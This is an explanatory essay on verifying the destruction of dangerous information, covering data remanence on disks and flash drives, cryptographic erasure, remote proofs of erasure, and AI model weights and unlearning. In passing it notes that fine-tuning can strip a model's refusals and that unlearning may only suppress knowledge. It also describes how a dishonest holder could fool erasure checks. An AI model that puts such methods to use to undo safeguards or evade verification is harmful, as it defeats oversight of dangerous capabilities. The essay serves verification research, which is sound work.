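# Can the deliberate destruction of dangerous information ever be verified?

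## What would it mean to verify that information is gone?

Destroying information means making recorded knowledge unusable, usually by erasing or wrecking whatever holds it. Armies burn codebooks before a retreat, hospitals wipe old computers before selling them, and a state that gives up a weapons programme may shred the design files. Developers of artificial intelligence now hold models and datasets that could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network, and someone may want these destroyed for similar reasons. Verifying the destruction means producing evidence that convinces someone other than the party who carried it out. A laboratory's own check that a deleted file is gone is useful, but it is not verification in this sense.

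### Why burning a file differs from scrapping a missile

When a government scraps a missile, the world has one fewer missile, and inspectors can count the pieces. But the same information can be held by many carriers, which are physical things such as disks, memory chips, sheets of paper and people who remember it. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and although a computer may log the copying, whoever controls the computer usually controls the log too. Each copy is as good as the original, so the information still exists if even one copy survives.

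In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) compare a locked safe with an encrypted file. Alice hands Bob the safe but not the key. If Bob later returns it in its original state, the return proves that he has given up the contents, even if the key becomes public the next day. If Alice gives him an encrypted file instead, Bob can send it back, or delete it on camera, and still have a copy to read as soon as he gets the key. Broadbent and Islam conclude that nobody can prove deletion with ordinary digital information alone. Their paper describes an exception that works because nobody can, in general, copy a quantum state, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary bits on the world's hard drives.

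### Four claims

Someone who announces that information is gone might mean any of four things. In rising order of strength:

1. This carrier is empty.
2. No other copy exists.
3. Nobody can recover the information from what its holder kept.
4. Nobody can produce it again.

It is hard to think of better evidence that a carrier is empty than the Guardian's destruction of its computer equipment in a London basement. On 20 July 2013 a senior editor and a computer expert used angle grinders to destroy the hard drives and memory chips that held files from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The work took more than three hours. Technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched, took notes and photographs, and left empty-handed, according to the Irish Times article *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*. The Intercept (2015)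 reported that GCHQ also had the editors destroy parts of the trackpad controllers, power controllers, keyboards and processors, though most people would have destroyed only the hard drive.

The same afternoon shows how little that evidence can establish about other copies. The paper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told the government about copies abroad, which were in Brazil and the United States. In DW's *Muzzling the press*, he calls the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". It was unusual for him to volunteer that other copies existed, and the dust and photographs would have looked the same if he hadn't.

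Deleted information may be recoverable from what the holder kept. If a company deletes every copy of a customer's letters but keeps a language model that it trained on them, the model may still be able to reproduce passages. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, warn that processed versions of data may encode most or all of the original, perhaps by accident, and that some machine learning models memorise their training data. They also give a simpler example. If a server stores files back to back, erasing one leaves a gap whose length reveals the size of the missing file. If each user's files are stored together, the files next to the gap may also reveal whose file it was.

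Suppose a baker burns the only card with a bread recipe and dies the next day without having told anyone. The baker's memory was the only other copy, and nothing in the kitchen shows the proportions. A rival with flour, an oven and patience may still arrive at the same loaf without seeing the card. Destroying records, however thoroughly, can't rule this out, because the recipe describes how the world works, which can still be tested by experiment.

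People often treat proof of one claim as proof of a stronger one. A company might cite a disk's shredding certificate in a press release as proof that the data no longer exists. A careful search for stray copies might be taken as evidence that nothing remains, even though a model trained on the data still exists. People make this mistake because an auditor can inspect a shredded disk but can't directly observe that no copies exist, so they rely on the evidence that is easiest to collect.

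### Searching for something that should not be there

Information is gone only if no copy survives. No number of unsuccessful searches can prove this, though a single surviving copy would disprove it. An unsuccessful search does make a hidden copy less likely. Suppose a verifier initially sees a 50% chance that a laboratory has hidden a copy, and the search would find a hidden copy 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls from 50% to about 9%.

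A verifier may not need certainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, allows that 90 per cent confidence might be enough. The weak point is the assumption that a search would find a surviving copy nine times out of ten. Somebody can estimate that figure for a search of one building, but not for a memory stick that could be anywhere on Earth. Averaging over hiding places also overstates the chance of detection, because a cheat doesn't pick a hiding place at random. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that a rational violator takes the route with the lowest chance of detection, so an inspection system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

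Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades, and they distinguish between correct and complete declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states use nuclear material only as their agreements allow, starting from what each state declares. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In IAEA training slides, correctness concerns the material a state has declared, and completeness concerns the absence of undeclared material. If a laboratory lists three drives and destroys them all, but a fourth is in someone's desk, its declaration was correct but incomplete, and examining the three destroyed drives will not reveal the fourth.

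According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the agency began to focus on completeness because undeclared material and activities had been found at undeclared locations in some states that had accepted comprehensive inspection. Until then, inspectors had looked mainly at declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness, which led to wider inspection powers in 1997. Even so, absolute assurance is impossible, according to the glossary, and the agency aims for "credible assurances". Its most favourable finding about a country, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, rests on having found no indication to the contrary. The IAEA also holds that nobody can deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the inspected state, which is a problem because the uncooperative states are the worrying ones.

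The destruction of information is harder to verify than the destruction of nuclear material. Nuclear material has mass, so inspectors can weigh it, compare the total with the records and investigate any shortfall. The International Atomic Energy Agency can also set a threshold quantity below which a loss matters less. A dangerous file has no such threshold, and an inventory can't show whether someone has copied it, because copying leaves the original intact. Files also take up almost no room. The proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* track AI chips partly because stored data and algorithms have a much smaller physical footprint than the hardware.

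### Infeasible for whom?

Because nobody can prove that recovery is impossible, standards used in practice are based on how difficult it would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, for instance, defines the sanitization of storage media as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Similarly, IAEA rules allow inspectors to stop tracking nuclear material once it has become "practicably irrecoverable", a phrase that does not rule out recovery by someone with unlimited money and time.

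An examiner has no way to test a bare claim that data is gone, but can test the claim that a well-equipped laboratory could not recover it in a month by hiring such a laboratory to try. The testable claim has to specify an opponent, and it can go out of date as recovery tools improve. It doesn't need to rule out recovery that would take more effort than producing the information from scratch, because a sensible attacker would then ignore the remains.

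But the effort-bounded standard helps only with the carriers and remains that the verifier knows about. It does nothing about a second copy in a drawer, which its owner can read without effort. Any claim that information is "infeasible to recover" therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the verifier knows about all the relevant objects.

### Provers, honest and otherwise

In the theory of proofs between computers, the prover is the party making a claim and the verifier is the party who needs convincing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies these terms to governments and companies, and notes that a prover may be trying to prove something false. When the claim is that information has been destroyed, a dishonest prover keeps a copy and wants the verifier to believe that none remains.

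Garg and colleagues consider only honest holders of data, and ask how such a holder could know that its own deletion procedures work. They compare two hypothetical histories. In one, a user gives the holder data and later asks the holder to delete it. In the other, the user never gives the holder anything. Deletion has succeeded if the holder's memory afterward, together with everything the holder has communicated to outsiders, looks the same or very nearly the same in both histories. A holder fails this test if a gap between files reveals that something was deleted, or if it kept anything it derived from the data. The test also rules out passing the data on to third parties, because the holder can no longer guarantee deletion there.

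The test works as a design target for a holder who wants to pass it, but it cannot catch a liar. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a holder cannot in general prove deletion to a user, since a malicious holder could always have made secret copies. They allow for exceptions in special settings, such as when there is a known limit on how much the holder can store or when the data is quantum. A follow-up paper, *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022), keeps the assumption that the holder is honest and describes it as necessary unless the holder has a quantum memory.

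Real provers don't always fit one of the two types. A company can make an incomplete declaration without meaning to deceive, for example by listing three drives and forgetting the nightly backup. The impossibility result also hurts honest provers, perhaps more than anyone. An honest prover and a careful liar can hand over identical evidence, such as shredded disks and signed statements, so the honest one has no sure way to prove its honesty.

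### What an AI developer would have to destroy

Three targets come up in discussions of AI, and they behave differently: weights, datasets and capabilities.

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer gives the model a vast number of examples and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying one is much easier. A fairly small model, with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

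Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer therefore can't credibly claim that every other copy is gone. This matters because advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to an estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The developer of a closed model at least controls the copies at first. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but that doesn't rule out an undetected theft.

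A dataset is a collection of files, such as text, images or laboratory measurements. Even after someone erases it, copies may remain elsewhere, and any model trained on it may still contain some of the data.

A capability is harder to define. It is what someone can make a model do, whether or not the model does it by default. A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to discuss them. The distinction matters because of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data to adapt it to some purpose, such as legal work. Someone who has the model's weights can also use fine-tuning to remove its refusals.

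Nobody can put a capability through a shredder, and a developer who wants to be rid of one usually wants to keep the rest of the model. Hence unlearning: altering a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field for language models, define the goal by comparison with an ideal. Let $p^*$ stand for the pattern of answers from a model retrained without the unwanted material. Unlearning then looks for a model whose own pattern of answers, $p_u$, comes as close to $p^*$ as possible:

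$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of the distance between two patterns of answers, and the formula gives the pattern with the smallest distance among those the method can reach. The definition concerns only answers, and two models could answer alike while one still holds the knowledge somewhere in its weights. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress it. This distinction matters in practice because even unlearning methods built to resist tampering have withstood only limited further training.

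A capability can also return after every copy of the old model is gone and nothing recoverable remains, because another developer with similar data and enough computing power can train a new model that does the same thing.

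## Can a storage device be shown to be empty?

The claim that a disk is empty is the weakest of the four and the easiest to test, because an examiner can take the disk apart and inspect it. Researchers have been testing this claim since the 1980s. They use the term "data remanence" for data that physically remains on a storage medium after someone has tried to erase it.

Deleting a file normally leaves its contents on the device until other data happens to overwrite them. CMRR, a magnetic recording research centre at the University of California, San Diego, explains in a tutorial that computers normally delete only the pointers to a file, because overwriting the contents takes far longer. Someone who wants the contents gone has to overwrite them deliberately, and how well that works depends on the medium.

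### Magnetic disks

A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches on a spinning platter. To overwrite a file, the drive's write head passes along the same track and magnetises the patches again. Peter Gutmann (1996), in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, argued that this leaves traces. The head never returns to exactly the same position, so slivers of the old track survive along the edges of the new one. It also fails to flip every magnetic region it passes, so the strength of a new bit depends slightly on the bit it replaced. In his example, a one written over a zero comes out as 0.95, and a one written over a one comes out as 1.05. The drive's own circuits treat both as a one. More sensitive equipment could measure the difference, subtract the signal that the new data should have produced, and recover a faint version of the old data.

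Gutmann concluded that each track holds an image of everything ever written to it, with older layers progressively fainter, and that intelligence agencies were practised at reading them. His full remedy was to overwrite the data 35 times, using patterns suited to the different ways drives encode data. He also suspected that agencies understated the requirements in public guidelines so that they could go on reading other people's disks. If he was right, a certificate of compliance with an official standard would have been weaker evidence of erasure than it appeared, and nobody outside the agencies could have known by how much.

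The scheme became far more popular than Gutmann wanted, and he complained on a cryptography mailing list that people treated it as a "voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits" (Gutmann, 2009). The 35 passes cover every common encoding method of the previous three decades, but each drive uses only one method, so no drive needs all 35. For modern drives he recommended a few passes of random data. He thought it unlikely that anyone could recover anything from a recent drive, except perhaps a single earlier layer of data.

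The evidence that overwritten data could be recovered had always been weak. A critique hosted by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) followed up Gutmann's references and found no example of anyone recovering sensitive information. In the experiments he cited, researchers examined individual bits under microscopes and always knew what data had been used for the overwriting.

Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar then attempted the recovery and published the results in 2008 as *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*. According to Wright's summary for SANS, a security training organisation, the team tested 17 models of hard drive, from an old 1-gigabyte model to drives current in 2006. Some drives were new, some were freshly formatted, and some had been filled with 32 rounds of random data to simulate use. The team wrote a tiny file, overwrote it, and examined the spot with a magnetic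 force microscope, which maps the magnetic field across a surface. They guessed each original bit from the readings, then compared their guesses with the true values at 76,800 points. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the team knew where the file had been and what it had contained.

After one overwrite, the best guesses were right a little over 56% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. That small advantage disappears quickly over a run of bits. If each guess is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting $n$ bits in a row right is

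$$P(n) = p^n$$

The chance of recovering a single byte (8 bits) intact is $0.56^8$, or just under 1%, compared with 0.4% for blind guessing. Each weight in the 7-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 16 bits, so the chance of recovering one intact is about 1 in 11,000. Someone who tried to rebuild the model this way would get something close to noise.

For some patterns the success rate fell to 36%, which Wright presents as worse than tossing a coin. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone who knew the guesses were usually wrong could reverse them and be right 64% of the time. But even then the chance of recovering a byte is under 3%, so the practical conclusion still holds.

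Wright considers the controversy settled, and it probably is for the drives and the microscope he tested. It is harder to say whether an intelligence agency has something better. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten hard disk. They added in a footnote that there may have been a non-public one. But manufacturers keep packing bits more tightly, which leaves any attacker with less to measure.

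A more ordinary worry is data that overwriting never reaches. When part of a disk becomes unreliable, the drive retires it and uses a spare area instead. The retired part may still hold data, and CMRR notes that overwriting by ordinary commands cannot erase it. Wright concedes, crediting the security researcher Fred Cohen, that normal use never overwrites many of the sectors on many larger drives, so a file deleted years ago may still be intact.

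### Flash drives

Solid-state drives, USB sticks and phones use flash memory, which holds bits as electric charge in tiny cells. The cells form pages, and typically 64 to 256 pages form a block. A drive can write to one page at a time but can only clear a whole block, so changing a page in place would mean clearing every other page in the block too. Instead, the controller, a small computer inside the drive, writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates an internal map so that the same address leads to the new page. The old page keeps its contents until the controller clears its block, which may be much later.

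Overwriting a file on a flash drive leaves the original where it was. The drive also contains more flash memory than the manufacturer advertises (6 to 25% more in the drives Wei and colleagues tested), and the computer cannot directly access the extra space. The researchers wrote 1,000 small files to one drive, dismantled it, and found as many as 16 stale copies of some files.

To find out what erasing does, the researchers had to bypass the controller. They filled drives with recognisable "fingerprints", each containing a serial number and a checksum, and applied an erasing method. Then they took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly through their pins. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200 and take only moderate skill. Sanitization is always relative to a level of effort, and at those prices a determined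 hobbyist could read a drive that fails this test.

Many drives have a built-in command that is meant to erase everything. Wei and colleagues tried it on 12 drives:

| What happened | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| The drive did not support the command | 4 |
| The command erased the drive reliably | 4 |
| The command failed unless someone had recently reset the drive's firmware | 2 |
| The drive returned a success message with all the data intact | 1 |
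| The drive encrypted its contents, so the result was impossible to check | 1 |

The two drives with the firmware problem at least returned an error. The drive with the false success message was so intact that a computer could still open its file system. An administrator who relied on that message would have certified the drive as empty while it still held its data.

Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, because writing that much data forces the controller to reuse nearly all of the drive's pages. But one drive still held about 1% of its data, roughly a gigabyte, after 20 passes. On another, a commercial four-pass program removed everything when the team had filled the drive in order, but left a single fingerprint when they had filled it in random order. So the outcome depends on how the drive was used before the wipe, which a later examiner is unlikely to know.

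The team tested 13 published protocols for erasing a single file, several of them government standards, along with commercial software, and all of them failed. Each left at least 4% of the file on a solid-state drive in its worst run, and the least effective left about three quarters. Gutmann's 35-pass method, designed for a different technology, left up to 4.3% on the solid-state drives and almost 72% on a USB stick. These figures are lower bounds, because the team tried several methods on the same drive and a later one could overwrite what an earlier one had missed. Overwriting all the free space 100 times still left 79 to 87% of the deleted data on the one solid-state drive tested this way.

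Reading a drive back after overwriting it, a common check in older standards, is also unreliable on flash drives. The US Air Force procedure that Wei and colleagues describe fills a drive with zeros, then ones, then an arbitrary character, and reads the drive back to confirm that only that character is present. This is reasonable evidence of erasure on a hard disk. On a flash drive, however, the read-back goes through the controller, which returns only the current page for each address, so the check can succeed while the old data is still in the chips on stale pages.

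These results are from 2011, and drives have changed. Computers now routinely send a command called TRIM when they delete a file. It identifies the addresses no longer in use so that the drive's controller can clear them in advance. Later tests of solid-state drives, presented at the digital forensics conference DFRWS, found that deleted data was mostly unrecoverable under TRIM. This is less useful to a verifier than to someone selling a laptop, because a verifier needs to know whether a particular drive is one of the exceptions. The controller also controls when the pages are cleared, and Wei and colleagues warned that TRIM had no reliable effect on security.

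Flash drives could be built to avoid these problems. Wei and colleagues designed changes to the controller's software that would let it destroy a stale page without clearing the whole block, by turning the page's remaining 1s into 0s. They tested this on real chips and in a simulated drive. On chips that store one bit per cell, it caused no errors in neighbouring data. On denser chips it always corrupted one other page, and on some it damaged more, so the controller would have to move good data first. Manufacturers would have to add this feature, and buyers would have to trust that they had done so correctly.

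Wei and colleagues' tests also covered only the digital level. An erased cell may hold a slightly different voltage depending on its previous value, much as Gutmann argued for magnetic disks. People in the industry told the team that one erasure may be enough for chips that store several bits per cell, because those already need tight control of the voltage, but may not be enough for chips that store one. The team did not investigate further, so "empty" in their results means that a normal read of the chip returns nothing.

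### Memory chips

A computer's working memory holds each bit as a charge that leaks away unless the machine constantly refreshes it. Halderman and colleagues showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips kept their contents for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when cold, long enough for the team to recover encryption keys. Wei and colleagues cite these "cold boot" attacks, and Gutmann's work on memory chips, as reasons why checking for physical traces in memory is difficult. Several different mechanisms can imprint old data on a chip.

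Graphics processors and similar AI chips hold a model's weights in the same general kind of memory while they run the model. The fading time for one type of chip may not apply to another, since it depends on the design and the temperature. Still, an inspector who can see that a machine is unplugged, warm and left alone for a day has little reason to worry about its working memory. The machine's solid-state drive, however, keeps its copy of the weights without power.

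### Deleting the key instead of the data

Many drives encrypt everything they store. The controller scrambles data with a secret key when writing it and unscrambles it when reading it. Deleting the key makes the data unreadable, so the data itself can be left in place. This is called cryptographic erasure. It took less than a second on one drive tested by Wei and colleagues, while CMRR estimates that overwriting a disk three times with ordinary commands takes up to several days. Cryptographic erasure also makes stale pages and retired blocks unreadable, if the drive encrypted them under the same key.

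Erasure then depends on destroying every copy of the key. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, which a person could write on a slip of paper. Someone who can keep the drive, or a copy of its encrypted contents, could appear to destroy a 14-gigabyte model while hiding only the key. If the key never leaves the drive, there may be only one copy to destroy. If a company manages its keys on a separate server, there may be backups, and verification again requires a search for [unlisted copies](#), this time of something much smaller.

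Unlike overwriting, cryptographic erasure leaves the data on the drive in encrypted form, so the cipher must also remain secure for as long as the information is dangerous. If someone keeps the drive and a weakness is later found in the cipher or in the way the drive generated its keys, they could recover the data, even if the erasure was secure when it was done.

Mistakes by manufacturers are the more immediate danger. Wei and colleagues had found bugs in ordinary erase commands, so they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would erase the key properly. In 2019, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel examined self-encrypting drives from major manufacturers and found some support for that suspicion. On several models, someone holding the drive could read the data without the owner's password, because the password didn't really protect the key. This shows that a manufacturer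 can sell a drive as encrypted when the encryption protects very little, but the flaw was in how the drives were locked, so it doesn't show that key deletion fails on them.

A verifier can't tell from an encrypted drive's chips whether the data is still recoverable. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the chips would give the same readings whether the owner had destroyed the key or kept a copy. For this reason, Wei and colleagues could not say whether erasure had succeeded on the encrypting drive they tested. They describe a hybrid method, called SAFE, that deletes the key and then clears every block of flash. It leaves the drive in a state in which an examiner can dismantle it and confirm that the blocks are blank. The examiner still has to take the deletion of the key on trust, but a surviving key would have no data left on the drive to unlock.

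### Drives that nobody wiped

Most data found on discarded drives is probably there because nobody properly erased it. Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat bought used hard drives in the early 2000s and found that the previous owners had properly wiped only a small minority of those that worked. Blancco, which sells erasure software and so has an interest in a high number, reported in 2019 that 42% of the used drives it had bought on eBay held leftover data, according to Inventive HQ's *NIST 800-88 Media Sanitization Complete Guide*. Neither survey is evidence that erasing doesn't work, because many of the sellers had probably never tried it or had only deleted their files.

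Many privacy programs try to erase deleted files by filling the drive's free space with one enormous file, but this can miss data. Garfinkel and Malan tested the technique on several file systems, the schemes an operating system uses to organise a disk. It overwrote file data effectively on three file systems used by Windows and Mac OS, but not on three used by Linux. In one case it missed as much as 60 megabytes on a 488-megabyte device. The program never wrote to those areas, so the failure had nothing to do with the physics of the device, and the user had no way of noticing it.

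For a developer destroying a model, failures like these are probably a bigger risk than microscopes. They are also easier to fix, since an inspector can catch an unwiped drive if it is listed on the inspector's checklist.

### What the US guideline asks for

On 26 September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its 2014 *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* with a final second revision, written by Ramaswamy Chandramouli of NIST and Eric Hibbard of Samsung Semiconductor. The guideline requires that recovering the data be infeasible for a given level of effort. Older government definitions, still listed in NIST's glossary entry on *sanitization*, are stricter and require that recovery be "not possible".

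NIST's media sanitization guidelines sort methods into three grades. Clearing protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection. Purging, as the previous edition defined it, makes recovery infeasible even with "state of the art laboratory techniques". Destroying means wrecking the storage device itself, but this qualifies only if laboratory recovery is infeasible, as BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, explains in its guide to the revision. Overwriting a file on a flash drive through ordinary commands is clearing at best, because a $200 chip reader may still recover the file even though the drive's normal connection no longer gives access to it.

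Physical methods don't guarantee the top grade either. Degaussers, a standard tool for destroying hard disks, wipe them with a strong magnetic field. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that had been evaluated for the US National Security Agency, and all the data survived, because flash doesn't store data magnetically. Shredding works on flash only if the pieces are small enough. The largest chip in the researchers' collection held 16 gigabytes, more than the 7-billion-weight model needs. A drive usually spreads a file over several chips, so a chip that survived shredding intact would normally hold only fragments of files, but those fragments could be large.

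In the revised guideline, NIST replaced its own detailed instructions for every technique except cryptographic erasure with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, an engineering standard for sanitizing storage, specifications from the National Security Agency, or another standard that the organisation has approved. The revision also covers how an organisation can come to trust a manufacturer's implementation of clearing and purging. This matters because a drive can report success with all its data intact, as in the case described earlier.

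The guideline separates verification from validation. As Stephen Connolly describes the split in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, written for Blancco, verification in NIST's narrow sense confirms that the erasing operation finished, while validation checks whether the data was effectively sanitized. When NIST announced the draft in July 2025, it presented validation as a way to improve security assurance. The drive with the false success message would have passed verification and failed validation. But both checks belong to a programme that an organisation runs for itself, so neither is verification in the sense of convincing an outsider.

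An outside inspector could use the method of Wei and colleagues, which gives about the most direct evidence possible that a drive is empty. The method destroys the drive, so the practical option is to test a random sample from a large batch. If a tenth of the drives in the batch still held data, the chance of picking 29 in a row that were blank would be $0.9^{29}$, or about 5%. The sampled drives must be the same model and have the same firmware as the rest of the batch, since Wei and colleagues found that results varied with both. The inspector must also be in the room, unless [a proof of erasure can work at a distance](#).

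Inspection poses a particular problem when the information is dangerous, because an inspector who recovers parts of a weapons file then possesses them. Inspectors can avoid this by filling test drives with a harmless pattern before the wipe, as Wei and colleagues did, but that tests the erasure method and doesn't show whether the drives that held the file are empty.

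## Can someone prove from a distance that they have erased something?

A verifier who can't visit a device can still check that its old data is gone by filling its memory with new data. If the memory has a fixed size and the device can show that it is storing that much of the verifier's data, it has no room for anything else. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for cheap networked sensors, whose operators might need to remove malware without collecting the devices.

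### Filling the memory

In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device can store, and the device sends them all back. The bits have to be random because a device could compress patterned data and use the space saved to keep old data. This version doesn't rely on unproven mathematics, but it makes a battery-powered sensor transmit its entire memory.

A short digest would save most of that effort. The obvious choice is a hash, a function that reduces any amount of data to a short fingerprint. Unfortunately, a device can compute a hash piece by piece as the data arrives, discard each piece, and give the right answer without having stored anything. Perito and Tsudik prevent this by sending an essential ingredient last:

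1. The verifier sends random data that fills the device's writable memory.
2. The device takes the final stretch of that data, at least 128 bits, as a key, and uses it to compute a digest of everything before it.
3. The verifier, who has the same data, computes the digest too and compares.

The device can't start computing the digest until it has the key, and by then it must already have stored the rest. This argument is plausible but informal. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that it doesn't specify what properties the digest function needs.

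Suppose the owner of an AI accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory wants to hide the 14-gigabyte model described earlier. The verifier sends 80 gigabytes of random data, which takes under two seconds on a 400-gigabit link. With the model still in memory, the accelerator has room for only 66 gigabytes of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so the other 14 gigabytes don't fit, and the accelerator can't compute the digest without them.

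The verifier can also save work by checking a random selection of blocks. If $m$ of the $d$ blocks are missing and the verifier checks $t$ of them, the chance of catching the gap is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right)^t$$

Here 17.5% of the data is missing, so 24 checks catch the cheat 99% of the time, and 71 checks miss it about once in 850,000 attempts. (Perito and Tsudik's own example, with 1% of the blocks missing and 512 checks, comes out at 99.4%, although they print 99.94%.)

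Smaller secrets are harder to detect. An owner who rounded each weight to four bits would have a somewhat worse model, but it would take up only 3.5 gigabytes and pass 71 checks about 4% of the time. More checks would lower that chance, but no realistic number would find a 32-byte encryption key. A digest of the whole memory should detect a key, unless the key is hidden in the working memory the device needs to compute the digest. In Perito and Tsudik's tests, the digest function alone used between 106 and 124 bytes, enough for three keys. They suggest including the working memory in the digest, but then the verifier has to simulate the device's calculation to know what that memory should contain.

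### Size, help and time

The proof works only if the verifier knows how much memory the machine has. A machine with 96 gigabytes that the verifier believes has 80 can keep the model and still complete the proof perfectly. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can't alter the hardware, and they note that software checks are impossible against someone who can. Their assumption is reasonable when the attacker is malware on a sensor, but much less so when the attacker is the company or government that owns the machine.

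The assumption fails for flash drives even if nobody tampers with them, because they contain more flash than advertised. On a one-terabyte drive, even the smallest surplus that Wei and colleagues found would come to 60 gigabytes, enough for four copies of the model, and the verifier's random data might not overwrite all of it. Even where the new data does replace the old, a proof of erasure shows that the device is storing the verifier's data but doesn't rule out physical traces of what was there before. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these proofs from tools that make data unrecoverable by forensic methods.

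The device must also have no outside help. With a network connection, it could send the random data to a second machine and have that machine compute the digest, without erasing its own memory. Perito and Tsudik assumed radio silence during the proof and suggested the verifier could enforce it by jamming.

Bursuc and colleagues replaced this requirement with a time limit. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and measures how long each answer takes. The device can communicate freely with a distant helper, but if the helper is far enough away, its answers will arrive too late, because no signal travels faster than light. An extra 150 metres of distance adds at least a microsecond to the round trip.

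Gil-Pons and colleagues tried seven such protocols on three small microcontrollers, clearing between 2 and 8 kilobytes. With the fastest hash function for each, the whole exchange took about 1 to 31 seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. The three mathematically proven secure against distant helpers guaranteed erasure of only 90% of the memory, using 71 timed questions and allowing a one in a thousand chance of error. Guaranteeing 99% would have taken hundreds of questions. One older protocol guaranteed erasure of just a thirty-second of the memory. Erasing 90% may be good enough for clearing malware off a sensor, but on an 80-gigabyte accelerator the remaining 10% could hold two copies of the rounded-off model.

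### Wiping an AI server

*Memory Wipes*, a write-up by the engineer samdorey, describes early attempts to do this on AI hardware at Amodo Design, an engineering company. The team first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and an attached drive. They then timed the calculations on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators and scaled up the results.

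Sending the random data is slow at this size. A full rack of servers can hold 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over one fast link. So the verifier sends a short seed instead, and the server generates the data from it. This creates a new way to cheat, since a server could throw some of the data away and regenerate it when asked. To prevent that, each stored value is a hash of several earlier values, arranged so that regenerating a missing one takes a long chain of calculations. If a cheat can compute $q$ hashes before the answer is due, and needs at least $\gamma$ hashes to regenerate a value, the scheme requires

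$$q < \gamma$$

The server's processor managed 40.9 million hashes a second, so with a time limit of one millisecond, $q$ is 40,900. The team set $\gamma$ to 65,536. But the server has to calculate a great many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single structure would have required about 2,000 times as many values as the memory could hold, and taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into chunks brought the estimate for one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system down to 43 minutes.

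That figure doesn't include the disks. The team's test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so a tray with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than a day to wipe. The server also has to wipe everything at once, or its owner could move the model between disks ahead of the wipe. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey leaves open how to wipe it.

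Less than 1 gibibyte per system should remain unwiped, to hold the operating system and drivers. That is too little space for the model, but more than enough for the key to an encrypted copy on another machine.

The one-millisecond limit is too short for a server to regenerate a value, but long enough for it to fetch hundreds of values from another server's memory. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) puts each such fetch at one or two microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for a fetch from the server's own memory. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Until someone demonstrates this, it would be safer to disconnect the cables between servers.

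Even a flawless proof of erasure covers only the memory it overwrites, and only from that moment on. An owner who had copied the model onto a memory stick an hour earlier would still pass.

### Trusting the chip

Another approach is remote attestation, in which a security chip inside the machine signs a record of the software that the machine has started. Perito and Tsudik describe a common version in which unchangeable code runs first, hashes the next program and stores the result in the chip. Each program then does the same for the one after it, until the operating system is running. A distant verifier compares the signed record with the expected one. If the expected software is a program that overwrites the memory or deletes a key, a matching record is evidence that the program ran. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) used attestation to obtain proofs of erasure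 for simple devices.

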